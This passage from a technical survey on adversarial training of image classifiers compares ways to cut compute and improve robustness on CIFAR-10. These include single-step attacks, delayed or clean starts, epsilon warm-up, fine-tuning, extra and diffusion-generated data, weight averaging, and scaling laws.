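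With such a check, N-FGSM takes about 2.2 passes per batch. On CIFAR-10 it reaches 95% of PGD-10's robust accuracy with a fifth of the passes, as long as it doesn't collapse, and none of its runs in the table above did. On a new dataset, nobody knows in advance whether it will collapse, and searching for settings that work can use up the compute it saves. *SORA* reports that halving N-FGSM's step raised its accuracy under PGD-10 from 18.8% to 37.1% on PathMNIST but lowered it from 48.7% to 39.8% on CIFAR-10. PGD-2 reached 40.8% under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, five points more than SORA, so adding a second attack step may take less compute there than tuning a single-step method.

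## Starting from clean training or weaker perturbations

Single-step attacks reduce the compute needed for every adversarial epoch. Another way to save compute is to keep the multi-step attack but omit or weaken it early in training. The weights are still far from their final values at that stage, so most of the attack's passes may go toward finding weaknesses that would disappear anyway.

### Perturbations from early epochs

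Gupta and colleagues tested this idea on a WRN-28-10 trained with PGD-10. They perturbed test images using the weights from each earlier epoch, then had the final network classify them. It classified images perturbed with early-epoch weights almost as accurately as clean ones. Perturbations from later epochs reduced its accuracy more, and this effect grew most sharply at the first learning-rate cut. A ResNet-50 showed the same pattern.

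Training on the early perturbations could still have been useful, even though they are clearly weak against the final network. Perturbations usually lose much of their strength when they move from one network to another. One of Gupta and colleagues' robust networks scored 49.7% under PGD-10, but 69.4% when the perturbations came from a separate, fully trained robust network. Leaving out the early attacks and measuring the result gives better evidence of whether they help.

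### Delayed adversarial training

Gupta and colleagues' method, delayed adversarial training, starts on clean batches and switches to PGD-10 once the clean training loss levels off. If L_i is the average training loss in epoch i, the switch comes after the first epoch in which

$$|L_i-\bar L|\ \le\ \frac{D}{100}\,\bar L,\qquad \bar L=\frac1W\sum_{j=1}^{W}L_{i-j}$$

The rule has two settings, the window W and the tolerance D, which Gupta and colleagues tuned by experiment. The switch also has to come before the first learning-rate cut. When they switched after the cut, both clean and robust accuracy were lower, probably because the weights could no longer move far enough to adapt.

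Their CIFAR-10 runs last 155 epochs, with the first cut at epoch 100. The versions with early stopping end soon after that cut. The accuracies below are under PGD-10:

| Network | Training | Full run | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | Regular | 48.5%, 14.7 hours | 49.2%, 10.9 hours |
| WRN-28-10 | Delayed | 49.7%, 7.8 hours | 53.6%, 4.1 hours |
| ResNet-50 | Regular | 41.0%, 6.8 hours | 42.3%, 5.0 hours |
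| ResNet-50 | Delayed | 41.1%, 3.7 hours | 41.6%, 1.8 hours |
| ResNet-18 | Regular | 37.0%, 2.5 hours | 40.6%, 1.9 hours |
| ResNet-18 | Delayed | 40.4%, 1.6 hours | 41.1%, 0.9 hours |

The training times suggest that the delayed WRN-28-10 run switched to adversarial training at around epoch 86. With early stopping, both WRN-28-10 runs ended near epoch 115, so the delayed run had only about 30 adversarial epochs. It was still more robust, including under a 100-step attack (51.2% against 47.4%). On CIFAR-100, delaying the attack cut training time by 42% to 46% and left robust accuracy unchanged.

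Gupta and colleagues also tried a shorter schedule on the WRN-28-10, where delayed training cut the time by 28%, from 9.5 hours for regular adversarial training to 6.8. They describe this schedule as about half as long as the original, but at the earlier speed, 9.5 hours would cover about 100 adversarial epochs, and 6.8 hours would cover about 33 clean epochs followed by 67 adversarial ones.

They report that the shorter schedule improved robust accuracy by almost two points over regular adversarial training, but it isn't clear whether they compared it with the short regular run or the long one. They called the two short runs comparable when they varied the strength of the test attack, so the delay itself may have added less than two points.

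### The Ignition Phase study

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, fix the switch in advance. Their runs last 100 epochs and use PGD-20 for the adversarial part. They varied the number of clean epochs at the start:

| Clean epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 40.1% |
| 10 | 68.4% | 40.4% |
| 20 | 68.4% | 40.2% |
| 30 | 68.1% | 40.1% |
| 40 | 67.1% | 39.1% |
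| 50 | 64.0% | 36.8% |
| 60 | 62.1% | 35.1% |

Training on clean images for up to 30 epochs does not reduce robustness, but training on them for longer does. Gupta and colleagues, however, spent more than half of a run on clean images without losing robustness. The learning-rate schedule may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues' learning rate was still at its peak of 0.1 when they switched to adversarial training. *Ignition Phase* uses a cosine schedule, so by epoch 60 the rate has fallen to about a third of its peak, and the network has to learn robustness with small steps. If this explanation is right, starting a new learning-rate cycle at the switch would allow a longer clean phase.

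Robust accuracy rises steeply in about the first five epochs after the switch to adversarial training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the clean phase has already taught the network useful features, such as edges and textures, so the adversarial phase only has to refine them. A vision transformer needed about ten epochs for the same rise, but it had also started from pretrained weights.

The clean phase improves final clean accuracy more reliably than robustness. In three comparisons on CIFAR-10, 20 clean epochs raised clean accuracy by 1.4 to 2.8 points. AutoAttack accuracy stayed at 36.2% in one comparison and rose in the other two, from 36.3% to 36.7% and from 35.7% to 36.6%. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 16.6% to 16.2%.

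All these networks are weak by current standards. Pang and colleagues reached 48.5% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18. The optimizer may explain part of the gap, since *Ignition Phase* uses Adam, and Pang and colleagues' network fell to 44.0% when they trained it with Adam. Testing the last checkpoint instead of the best may explain another part. Even if a clean phase doesn't harm a weak recipe, it could still reduce the robustness of a stronger one.

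### One budget in passes

At 391 batches per epoch, 100 epochs of PGD-10 take

$$100\times391\times11=430{,}100\ \text{passes}$$

Replacing the first 30 epochs with clean training gives

$$30\times391\times1+70\times391\times11=312{,}800\ \text{passes}$$

This saves 27.3%, slightly less than the 30% of epochs that no longer include an attack, because those epochs still need one pass per batch for the weight update. In general, if a share s of the epochs is clean and an adversarial epoch costs r times as much as a clean one, the saving is

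$$s\left(1-\frac1r\right)$$

With r = 11, the saving is 91% of s. The saving in time is slightly smaller, because adversarial epochs take less time than would be expected from their number of passes. In *Ignition Phase*, a clean epoch takes 19.25 seconds and a PGD-20 epoch takes 123.85, so r is 6.4 and 30 clean epochs save 25.3%. Ten clean epochs save 8.4%, the lower end of the paper's range of 8% to 25%. Wang and colleagues calculated these savings from epoch times rather than timing whole runs. Gupta and colleagues timed whole runs and saved 28% with about 33 clean epochs in 100, which fits the same formula.

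Delaying the attack saves much less compute when the attack adds little computation to begin with. With FGSM, r is 2, so making 30 of 100 epochs clean would save only 15%.

### Fine-tuning a clean network

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, train on clean images until the network is finished, then add a short adversarial phase with its own learning-rate schedule. They train a WRN-28-10 on clean images for 200 epochs, cutting the rate at epochs 60, 120 and 160. The adversarial phase lasts ten epochs and uses Adam. A workshop version of the paper by Jeddi and colleagues gives the learning rate for epoch e of this phase:

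$$\eta(e)=\begin{cases}0.0001\,e & 1\le e\le 5\\[1ex]\dfrac{0.0005}{2^{\,e-5}} & 6\le e\le 10\end{cases}$$

The learning rate climbs from 0.0001 to 0.0005 in five epochs, then halves every epoch and ends at about 0.000016. Jeddi and colleagues call this "slow start, fast decay". The slow start should keep the network from losing what it learned on clean images, and the fast decay should let the weights settle before the network overfits. Raising the rate again avoids the problem that Gupta and colleagues had when they switched to adversarial training after cutting the rate.

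The network reached 88.2% clean accuracy and 51.7% robust accuracy under PGD-20. When the clean phase included 500,000 extra images, robust accuracy rose to 52.8%, although the adversarial phase used only the original training set.

Jeddi and colleagues compare this with 45.8% for PGD training, but that figure comes from the older recipe of Mądry and colleagues. Rice and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached 56.8% at its best checkpoint and 48.6% at its last. The fine-tuned network is therefore more robust than an overfitted one but about five points behind one with early stopping. Rice and colleagues used a weaker test attack, but that probably explains less than half of the gap, since Gupta and colleagues' best WRN-28-10 lost only 1.7 points when tested with PGD-20 instead of PGD-10.

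Jeddi and colleagues did not report AutoAttack accuracy, and a limited search found no later AutoAttack test of their networks. For a similar network, Pang and colleagues measured accuracy 4.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10. The same drop would put Jeddi and colleagues' result at about 47%, but this is only a guess because the gap varies so much between training methods.

The reported training time is 486 minutes, roughly a tenth of the time for full PGD training. This can't include the clean phase, because the paper lists about 750 minutes for clean training of the same network on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images. Together the two phases take about 1,240 minutes, so the saving is roughly fourfold. If fine-tuning used ten attack steps, the passes add up as follows:

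$$\underbrace{200\times391}_{\text{clean}}+\underbrace{10\times391\times11}_{\text{adversarial}}\approx121{,}000$$

Nearly two thirds of them go to the clean phase. A 110-epoch PGD-10 run takes 473,000.

Anyone who already has a clean network needs to run only the adversarial phase. On ImageNet, Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned a publicly available ResNet-50 in 32 hours. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, it reached 69.5% clean accuracy and 43.0% accuracy under PGD attack. They list 45.0% robust accuracy for full PGD training, which took about 280 hours, and 43.5% for FGSM training, which took 12 hours but gave clean accuracy 8.5 points lower than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 that had been trained on around a billion additional images raised robust accuracy to 50.5%.

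To support their choice of schedule, Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned one clean network six times, halving the learning rate every 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 epochs. The longer the rate stayed constant, the more robust the network became on training images and the less robust on test images. But longer plateaus also mean more training. Summed over the whole run, the learning rates are equivalent to only two epochs at the starting rate when the rate halves every epoch, but can approach 200 with 100-epoch plateaus. The experiment supports a short adversarial phase but doesn't show that the shape of their schedule is better than, say, a ten-epoch cosine.

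### Raising ε gradually

Liu and colleagues attack from the start but begin with tiny perturbations. If d is the current epoch and D the length of the warm-up, their linear and cosine schedules are

$$\epsilon_{\text{lin}}(d)=\epsilon_{\min}+(\epsilon_{\max}-\epsilon_{\min})\frac dD$$

$$\epsilon_{\cos}(d)=\epsilon_{\min}+\frac{\epsilon_{\max}-\epsilon_{\min}}{2}\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\Big)$$

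Training uses these values until they reach the target ε, then stays at the target. On CIFAR-10, ε_min is 0, ε_max is 16/255 and the target is 8/255, so both schedules reach the target halfway through the warm-up. Liu and colleagues appear to set D to the length of the run. In a 200-epoch run, ε would then be, in pixel levels:

| Schedule | Epoch 25 | Epoch 50 | Epoch 75 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
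| Linear | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Cosine | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 8.0 |

A smaller ε widens the range of usable learning rates because it shrinks the jumps in the gradient that limit the step size. If the largest possible jump at the full ε were 80% of the gradient's length, the highest learning rate certain to lower the loss would be a fifth of the rate in standard training. At a quarter of ε, with the same gradient, the largest jump would be 20% and the highest rate would be four fifths of the standard one. The gradient at the start of training is also longer when ε is small, which raises the limit further and helps a run with a low learning rate make early progress. By the time ε reaches its target, the weights have left the difficult starting region.

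Warming up ε doesn't reduce the number of passes, since every CIFAR-10 batch still gets ten attack steps. Any benefit has to come from higher accuracy. The next table shows robust accuracy under 100-step PGD with an automatically adjusted step size. VGG is an older type of network without residual connections.

| Network | Constant ε | Linear | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, final network | 42.7% | 44.3% | 43.8% |
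| ResNet-18, three networks combined | 49.7% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| VGG, final network | 41.8% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| VGG, three networks combined | 44.6% | 45.7% | 45.6% |

For the combined results, Liu and colleagues reset the learning rate and ε after epochs 100 and 150, saved the network at the end of each period and combined the predictions of all three. This takes no extra training but triples the compute needed for each prediction. For ResNet-18 at constant ε, it added about seven points, far more than the warm-up did.

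Pang and colleagues found no benefit from the warm-up. They raised ε linearly over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs of a 110-epoch run and got 48.4%, 48.2% and 48.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.5% at constant ε. Their ramp was much shorter than Liu and colleagues' ramp, and they tested the best checkpoint, whereas Liu and colleagues tested the network after all 200 epochs. Liu and colleagues' gain for ResNet-18 could therefore have come from reducing robust overfitting, which choosing the best checkpoint would have achieved anyway.

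Another approach, curriculum adversarial training, raises the number of attack steps instead of ε, so its early epochs take fewer passes. In *Ignition Phase*, it scored 34.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 35.7% for ordinary PGD training. The method also attacks validation images after every epoch to decide when to strengthen the attack, which offsets some of the saved compute.

### When an abrupt switch fails

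*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) adapts large pretrained networks to small datasets of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and everyday objects. Its 50-epoch runs use clean images for the first 12 epochs, raise ε linearly until epoch 37 and then hold it constant.

Training at full attack strength from the start (constant ε) often failed in these runs. For the vision transformer Swin at a budget of 4/255, it gave 7.7% clean accuracy and 4.8% robust accuracy on the aircraft dataset, compared with 73.8% and 32.0% for the gradual schedule. At 8/255, the gradual schedule gave higher robust accuracy in 28 of 30 combinations of network and dataset. Its advantage was less consistent at 4/255, where constant ε gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of the 30.

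Ngnawé and colleagues also tried switching directly from clean images to the full ε, as Gupta and colleagues do. Unless the switch came very early, accuracy dropped to its starting level and never recovered. They suggest that near a clean pretrained network, lowering the clean loss and lowering the adversarial loss can require opposite changes to the weights. An abrupt switch may work on CIFAR because there are more images per class and many more updates in which to recover. On a small dataset, the gradual version looks safer. It also keeps some of the saving, because the 12 clean epochs need no attack, which cuts the number of passes by 21% with their seven-step attack.

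### A better start or just early stopping?

A clean phase also shortens the adversarial phase, which leaves less time for robust overfitting. Gupta and colleagues found that delayed training ended with a higher training loss and higher robust test accuracy than regular training, and took this as a sign of better generalization. Stopping regular training earlier could produce the same pattern.

Their early-stopping results are a partial check. When both methods stop early, the delayed network is 4.4 points more robust for WRN-28-10 and 0.5 points more robust for ResNet-18, but 0.7 points less robust for ResNet-50. The two small differences could easily be noise.

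The large difference may still be due to overfitting. Gupta and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0002, and Pang and colleagues found that wide networks with weak weight decay start to overfit well before a learning-rate cut at epoch 100. If that happened here, epoch 115 was too late to stop training the regular WRN-28-10, which had trained on perturbed images from the beginning.

To separate the two effects, someone would need to add a run that starts from random weights and has the same adversarial phase as the delayed run. For the 100-epoch budget, the comparison would be:

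1. 100 epochs of PGD-10.
2. 30 clean epochs, then 70 epochs of PGD-10.
3. 70 epochs of PGD-10 from random weights, with the same learning rates as the last 70 epochs of run 2.

All three runs would need several seeds and AutoAttack results for both the best and last checkpoints. If run 3 matches run 2, the clean phase adds nothing and the gain comes from the shorter adversarial phase. If run 2 is better, the clean start helps, though run 2 also takes 11,730 more passes. Extending run 3 to 73 epochs would make their compute equal.

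Run 3 will probably be hard to beat. When Rice and colleagues cut the learning rate at epoch 60 instead of epoch 100, which shortens the run to about 70 epochs, their ResNet-18 lost only 0.7 points of robust accuracy. None of the CIFAR-10 studies of clean starts described here includes such a run.

Two other results suggest that a clean start itself can help. Ngnawé and colleagues saw almost no robust overfitting in their fine-tuning runs, so early stopping can't explain their gains. In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025), a method that uses a clean network to guide a robust one had lower clean and robust accuracy when the robust network didn't start from clean weights. But the first result comes from large pretrained networks and the second from a method with other components, so neither shows whether a clean start itself helps ordinary PGD training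 on CIFAR-10.

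## Extra data, weight averaging and the best use of a large budget

Training for longer on CIFAR-10 alone is a poor use of a large budget, because a network trained for 200 epochs with step decay is usually less robust at the end than it was around epoch 110. Long schedules start to help when the network has more images to learn from.

### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, worked out how many examples robust learning needs in a simple problem with two classes. The label y is +1 or −1, and an example is a list of d numbers,

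$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z$$

where θ* is the center of class +1 and z is random noise. A typical coordinate of θ* is about 1, while the noise σ can be as large as a constant times d^{1/4}. For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, d^{1/4} is about 7.4, so noise can swamp the signal in any single coordinate.

Standard learning still needs only one labeled example. A linear classifier with weights yx has at most 1% error with high probability, because it adds up weak evidence from all the coordinates and the noise mostly cancels.

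An attacker who can change every coordinate by ε gets around this cancellation. The attack lowers the classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so noise in the weights always helps the attacker. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. The attack then costs the classifier roughly εdσ/√n, while the signal is worth about d. Leaving out constants, the signal wins once

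$$n\ \gtrsim\ \epsilon^2\sigma^2\ \approx\ \epsilon^2\sqrt d$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has a robust error of almost 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Extra compute can't help, because the proof allows the algorithm unlimited computing power. They also proved that about this many examples are enough. At a fixed ε, doubling the width and height of an image doubles √d and so roughly doubles the number of examples required.

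However, the gap depends on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is either −1 or +1, and rounding each one to the nearer value undoes the attack completely, so one example is enough for robust learning too. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so a similar approach works for them: adding a thresholding layer to the network greatly reduced the number of images it needed for robust learning. On CIFAR-10, the same layer made no noticeable difference.

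Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of real datasets. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy leveled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

The extra images don't all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. The stability part measures how often a perturbation changes the prediction, which requires no labels. In their theory, enough unlabeled data makes robust learning almost as easy as standard learning. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more data can also lower a robust model's clean accuracy.

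### Extra photographs and longer runs

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, added 500,000 photographs from a large web collection to CIFAR-10, with labels supplied by a standard classifier. They trained for different numbers of epochs, each time cutting the learning rate halfway and three quarters of the way through, and kept the best checkpoint. The figures are robust accuracy under AutoAttack combined with one further attack:

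| Epochs | CIFAR-10 only | With extra photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.3% | – |
| 100 | 49.9% | 53.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| 400 | 50.2% | 58.4% |
| 800 | – | 57.0% |

Training for 400 epochs instead of 100 added 5.2 points with the extra photographs but only 0.3 without them. The best training length doubled from 200 epochs to 400, but 800 was too long.

The extra photographs also made the shape of the schedule less important:

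| Schedule | CIFAR-10 only | With extra photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Step decay | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| Cosine | 47.5% | 57.9% |
| Exponential decay | 47.7% | 56.6% |

Step decay beat cosine by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 alone, but by only 0.5 with the extra photographs. With more data, the network overfits less at the intermediate learning rates where a cosine schedule spends many epochs, so the slow decay does less harm. When Gowal and colleagues combined the photographs with weight averaging and a much larger network, cosine was 0.24 points ahead, which is within the variation between their repeated runs.

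Extra data can also be a better use of compute than a stronger attack. Training with the photographs and two attack steps gave 53.9% robust accuracy, compared with 51.3% for training without them and with 16 steps. If an epoch covers 50,000 images in both cases, the two-step run takes 400 epochs × 3 passes = 1,200 passes per image and the 16-step run takes 200 × 17 = 3,400, so the two-step run produced the more robust network with about a third of the compute.

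The added images have to resemble the original ones to help. Increasing the number of added photographs from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points, but a further increase to a million lowered accuracy slightly, probably because the later additions were less likely to show one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

### How averaging replaces part of the decay

Averaging the weights steadies them much as a low learning rate does. The earlier model with one weight and the loss ½λθ² shows by how much. If the gradient noise has variance s², the weight itself fluctuates with a variance of about ηs²/2λ at a low constant rate η. At a high rate, an exponential moving average of the weight has a variance of about

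$$\frac{(1-\tau)\,s^2}{2\lambda^2}$$

as long as it covers many more updates than the weight takes to settle. The average is therefore as steady as a weight trained at a learning rate of (1 − τ)/λ. With λ = 1 and τ = 0.995, a run at a rate of 0.2 gives an average as steady as a run at 0.005. The underlying weight still takes large steps, so it can cover ground quickly.

In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, the averaged weights reached about 50% accuracy under PGD-40 early in training. By the end of the run, averaging had added 1.41 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.73 with the extra photographs. The schedule already lowered the learning rate in these runs, so averaging replaced only part of the decay. The averaged weights also stayed near their best for about 25 epochs, so the exact moment of early stopping matters less.

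Averaging stops helping when the weights drift toward a worse solution. With τ = 0.995, the average covers roughly the last 200 updates, which is half an epoch with batches of 128 and about eight epochs with batches of 2,048. Robust overfitting lasts much longer than that, so the averaged weights also lose robustness. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) saw this decline after the learning-rate cut when they trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but not when they added 500,000 extra photographs.

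Rebuffi and colleagues concluded that weight averaging helps most when the versions of the network being averaged are about equally robust. They tested this with CutMix, which mixes training images. Without averaging, CutMix prevented overfitting, but its best checkpoint was no better than the best one trained with the usual random crops. With averaging, a WRN-28-10 reached 57.5% robust accuracy using CutMix, compared with 54.4% using random crops. Both figures are averages over ten networks, with standard deviations below 0.4 points.

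This conclusion seems to conflict with Gowal and colleagues' finding that averaging helped less when they had more data and so less overfitting. Batch size may explain the difference. They used batches of 128 without the photographs and 1,024 with them, but raised the learning rate only fourfold. By the usual rule of thumb, noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so training with the photographs had half as much noise for averaging to remove. The gain from averaging was also about half as large. Two results are too few to establish this explanation, but it would reconcile the two groups' findings.

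### Images from a generator

A generative model can supply extra training images without outside photographs. Rebuffi and colleagues drew a million images from each of three generators trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, and mixed them with the originals. Images from two older types of generator raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 1.1 and 1.6 points. Images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step, raised it by 6.3 points to 60.7%. Only the diffusion images prevented robust overfitting. The runs with added images lasted 800 epochs instead of 400, but the longer run would not have helped on CIFAR-10 alone.

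One reason may be that diffusion images fill gaps between the training images. Rebuffi and colleagues found each new image's closest match among the training images, the test images and the other new images. For CutMix, 84% of the matches were training images and 4% were test images. For the diffusion model, the shares were 22% and 20%, so the closest match was an unseen test image almost as often as an image the model had trained on.

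All of the generator's information about the classes comes from those 50,000 images. The limit that Schmidt and colleagues proved applies to any procedure that starts from n examples, including one that first trains a generator on them. The gains on CIFAR-10 therefore mean that ordinary adversarial training left much of the information in the training set unused.

### Long schedules with generated images

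Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, repeated the experiment with a newer diffusion model and much longer runs. They trained with TRADES and ten attack steps, averaged the weights with τ = 0.995, and used a schedule they describe as cyclic with cosine annealing and an initial learning rate of 0.2. An epoch still covers 50,000 images, of which 70% or 80% are generated, so a larger set of generated images adds variety without lengthening the epoch.

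The first comparison varies the number of epochs for a WRN-28-10 with batches of 2,048. All accuracies are under AutoAttack.

| Generated images | Epochs | Best epoch | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 86 | 54.6% | 44.9% |
| None | 800 | 88 | 53.1% | 44.6% |
| 20 million | 400 | 370 | 63.7% | 63.8% |
| 20 million | 800 | 755 | 65.7% | 65.6% |
| 20 million | 1,200 | 1,154 | 66.3% | 66.6% |
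| 20 million | 1,600 | 1,593 | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| 20 million | 2,000 | 1,978 | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 2,358 | 67.3% | 67.3% |

With 20 million generated images, robust overfitting disappeared. Doubling the run from 400 epochs to 800 added 1.8 points, and doubling it again added 1.5. The last 800 epochs added only 0.2 points, which could be noise, since five repeated runs of a similar recipe had a standard deviation of 0.12.

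Without generated images, both runs lost more than eight points after their best checkpoint, despite weight averaging. They peaked at almost the same epoch, although one schedule was twice as long as the other. If the learning rate followed a plain cosine, it was still at 89% of its starting value when the shorter run peaked and 97% when the longer one did, so overfitting began before the rate had fallen much. But the rate may have been low enough for overfitting from the start, since by the same rule of thumb, a rate of 0.2 with batches of 2,048 corresponds to only about 0.0125 with batches of 128.

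The second comparison varies the number of generated images in a 400-epoch run with batches of 512. Each run draws 14 million generated images in total, so the average number of times the network sees each one follows from the size of the set:

| Generated images | Times each appears | Best epoch | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
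| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 395 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 395 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Overfitting nearly disappeared with 200,000 generated images and was absent with 500,000 or more. In the first three rows, the best checkpoint came when the network had seen its most frequent images about 90 to 120 times. This suggests that the number of repeats, more than the number of epochs, determines when overfitting begins, although three runs are weak evidence.

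Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains beyond 500,000 images to the network's limited size. The run length must matter as well, because a run that draws 14 million generated images can't make full use of 50 million and would benefit little from having 50 million instead of 20 million. More images and more epochs work best together. With one million images, going from 400 epochs to 800 (and from batches of 512 to 1,024) added only 0.6 points, a third of what the same change added with 20 million.

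The longest runs set records for their time. A WRN-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images reached 70.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100. Better images also improved robustness. Wang and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. A WRN-28-10 reached 57.8% robust accuracy with images at an FID of 35.5 and 63.4% at an FID of 1.8.

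Diffusion models may be useful for their internal representations as well as the images they generate. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers to match these representations and reports that this improves adversarial training across settings and datasets.

### A scaling law for robustness

A larger budget can go to a larger network or to more images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set out to find the best split. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, showing each image only about once, and fitted this formula to the test loss:

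$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and L is the TRADES loss under a 40-step attack. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second. The third term remains however large the budget is, and only better images can lower it. A second fit converts the loss into robust accuracy under the same attack, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

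$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

Training takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations. An adversarial update with TRADES and ten attack steps takes as much arithmetic as 27 forward passes, nine times the three needed for a standard update. The attack accounts for 21 of the 27, and the other six are used to compute the loss and its gradient on both the clean and the perturbed version of each image.

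Minimizing L for a fixed number of operations C gives

$$N\propto C^{0.48},\qquad D\propto C^{0.52}$$

With ten times the compute, the best choice should therefore be a network about 3.0 times as large and 3.3 times as many images. A different fitting method, which takes the lowest loss at each budget from the training curves, favors larger networks somewhat more than the formula does. With good images, its exponents were 0.56 for the network and 0.43 for the data. With poor images (an FID of 35.5), they were 0.73 and 0.27, since more bad images add little. Some of the points this method uses may come from runs whose learning rate had not finished decaying.

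Every run had its own cosine schedule, and Bartoldson and colleagues searched for suitable learning rates and batch sizes beforehand. The last column converts each rate to a batch of 128, again by dividing it by the batch size:

| Training images | Equivalent epochs of CIFAR-10 | Batch size | Learning rate | Rate at batch 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 million | Up to 200 | 1,024 | 0.3 | 0.038 |
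| Up to 200 million | Up to 4,000 | 2,048 | 0.2 | 0.013 |
| 300 million | 6,000 | 2,048 | 0.1 | 0.006 |

Longer runs did better with lower learning rates, so a schedule tuned on a short run may start too high for a longer one. The search tried only a few settings and compared them by test accuracy, so the exact values are less certain than the trend.

According to the formula, the record network of Wang and colleagues was too large for the number of images it had seen. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network with the same compute, and then a larger one with more. The operation counts here come from 7,822·N·D:

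| Network | Weights | Training images | Training operations | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 267 million | 100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | About 340 million | About 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 73.71% |

The WRN-82-8 needs less than a third as many operations as the earlier record network to classify an image, but training it took as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the earlier record with 20% fewer training operations. They also found that a network half the best size for a given loss can reach that loss if it trains on more images, which takes only about 10% more compute. This is attractive if the network will be in use for a long time.

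### How much compute another point takes

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a gloomier forecast. They trained 320 WideResNets, varying the loss, the number of attack steps, the size of the network and the amount of data, and fitted a power law to the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute:

$$\text{accuracy}\propto C^{\,0.01}$$

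Going from 70% to 71% then takes (71/70)^{100}, or about four, times as much compute. The exponent is given to only one significant digit, so the factor could be anywhere from 2.6 to 17.

For the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, the best split of compute, with images of the quality they used for the fit (an FID of 1.65), gives approximately

$$L\approx0.56+41\,C^{-0.117}$$

The next table shows how many times more compute each fit implies for one more point, assuming that AutoAttack accuracy is one point below accuracy under the 40-step attack:

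| Robust accuracy | Debenedetti and colleagues | Range from rounding | Bartoldson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 61% | 5.2 | 3.0–27 | 1.5 |
| 70% to 71% | 4.1 | 2.6–17 | 2.0 |
| 74% to 75% | 3.8 | 2.4–15 | 2.8 |
| 80% to 81% | 3.5 | 2.3–12 | About 50 |

The actual records fall near the last column. The WRN-94-16 used nearly seven times as much compute as the WRN-82-8 and gained 2.1 points, so compute grew by a factor of about 2.5 for each point gained.

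Data explains much of the disagreement at 60% and 70%. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million generated images and 400 epochs, so their larger budgets went mainly to bigger networks and more attack steps, while Bartoldson and colleagues increased both the number of images and the network size. Debenedetti and colleagues found that accuracy improved faster with compute when they used generated images. Their recipe was also weaker, and they got only 59.9% when they tried to reproduce a published result of 63.6%. Their best network reached 60.1%, so the rows above 60% extend their fit beyond anything they trained.

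At 80% the order reverses because the power law has no ceiling and would eventually predict an accuracy above 100%, while the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues levels off at about 84% with their best images and about 90% with perfect ones. They estimate that reaching the higher level would take around 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs.

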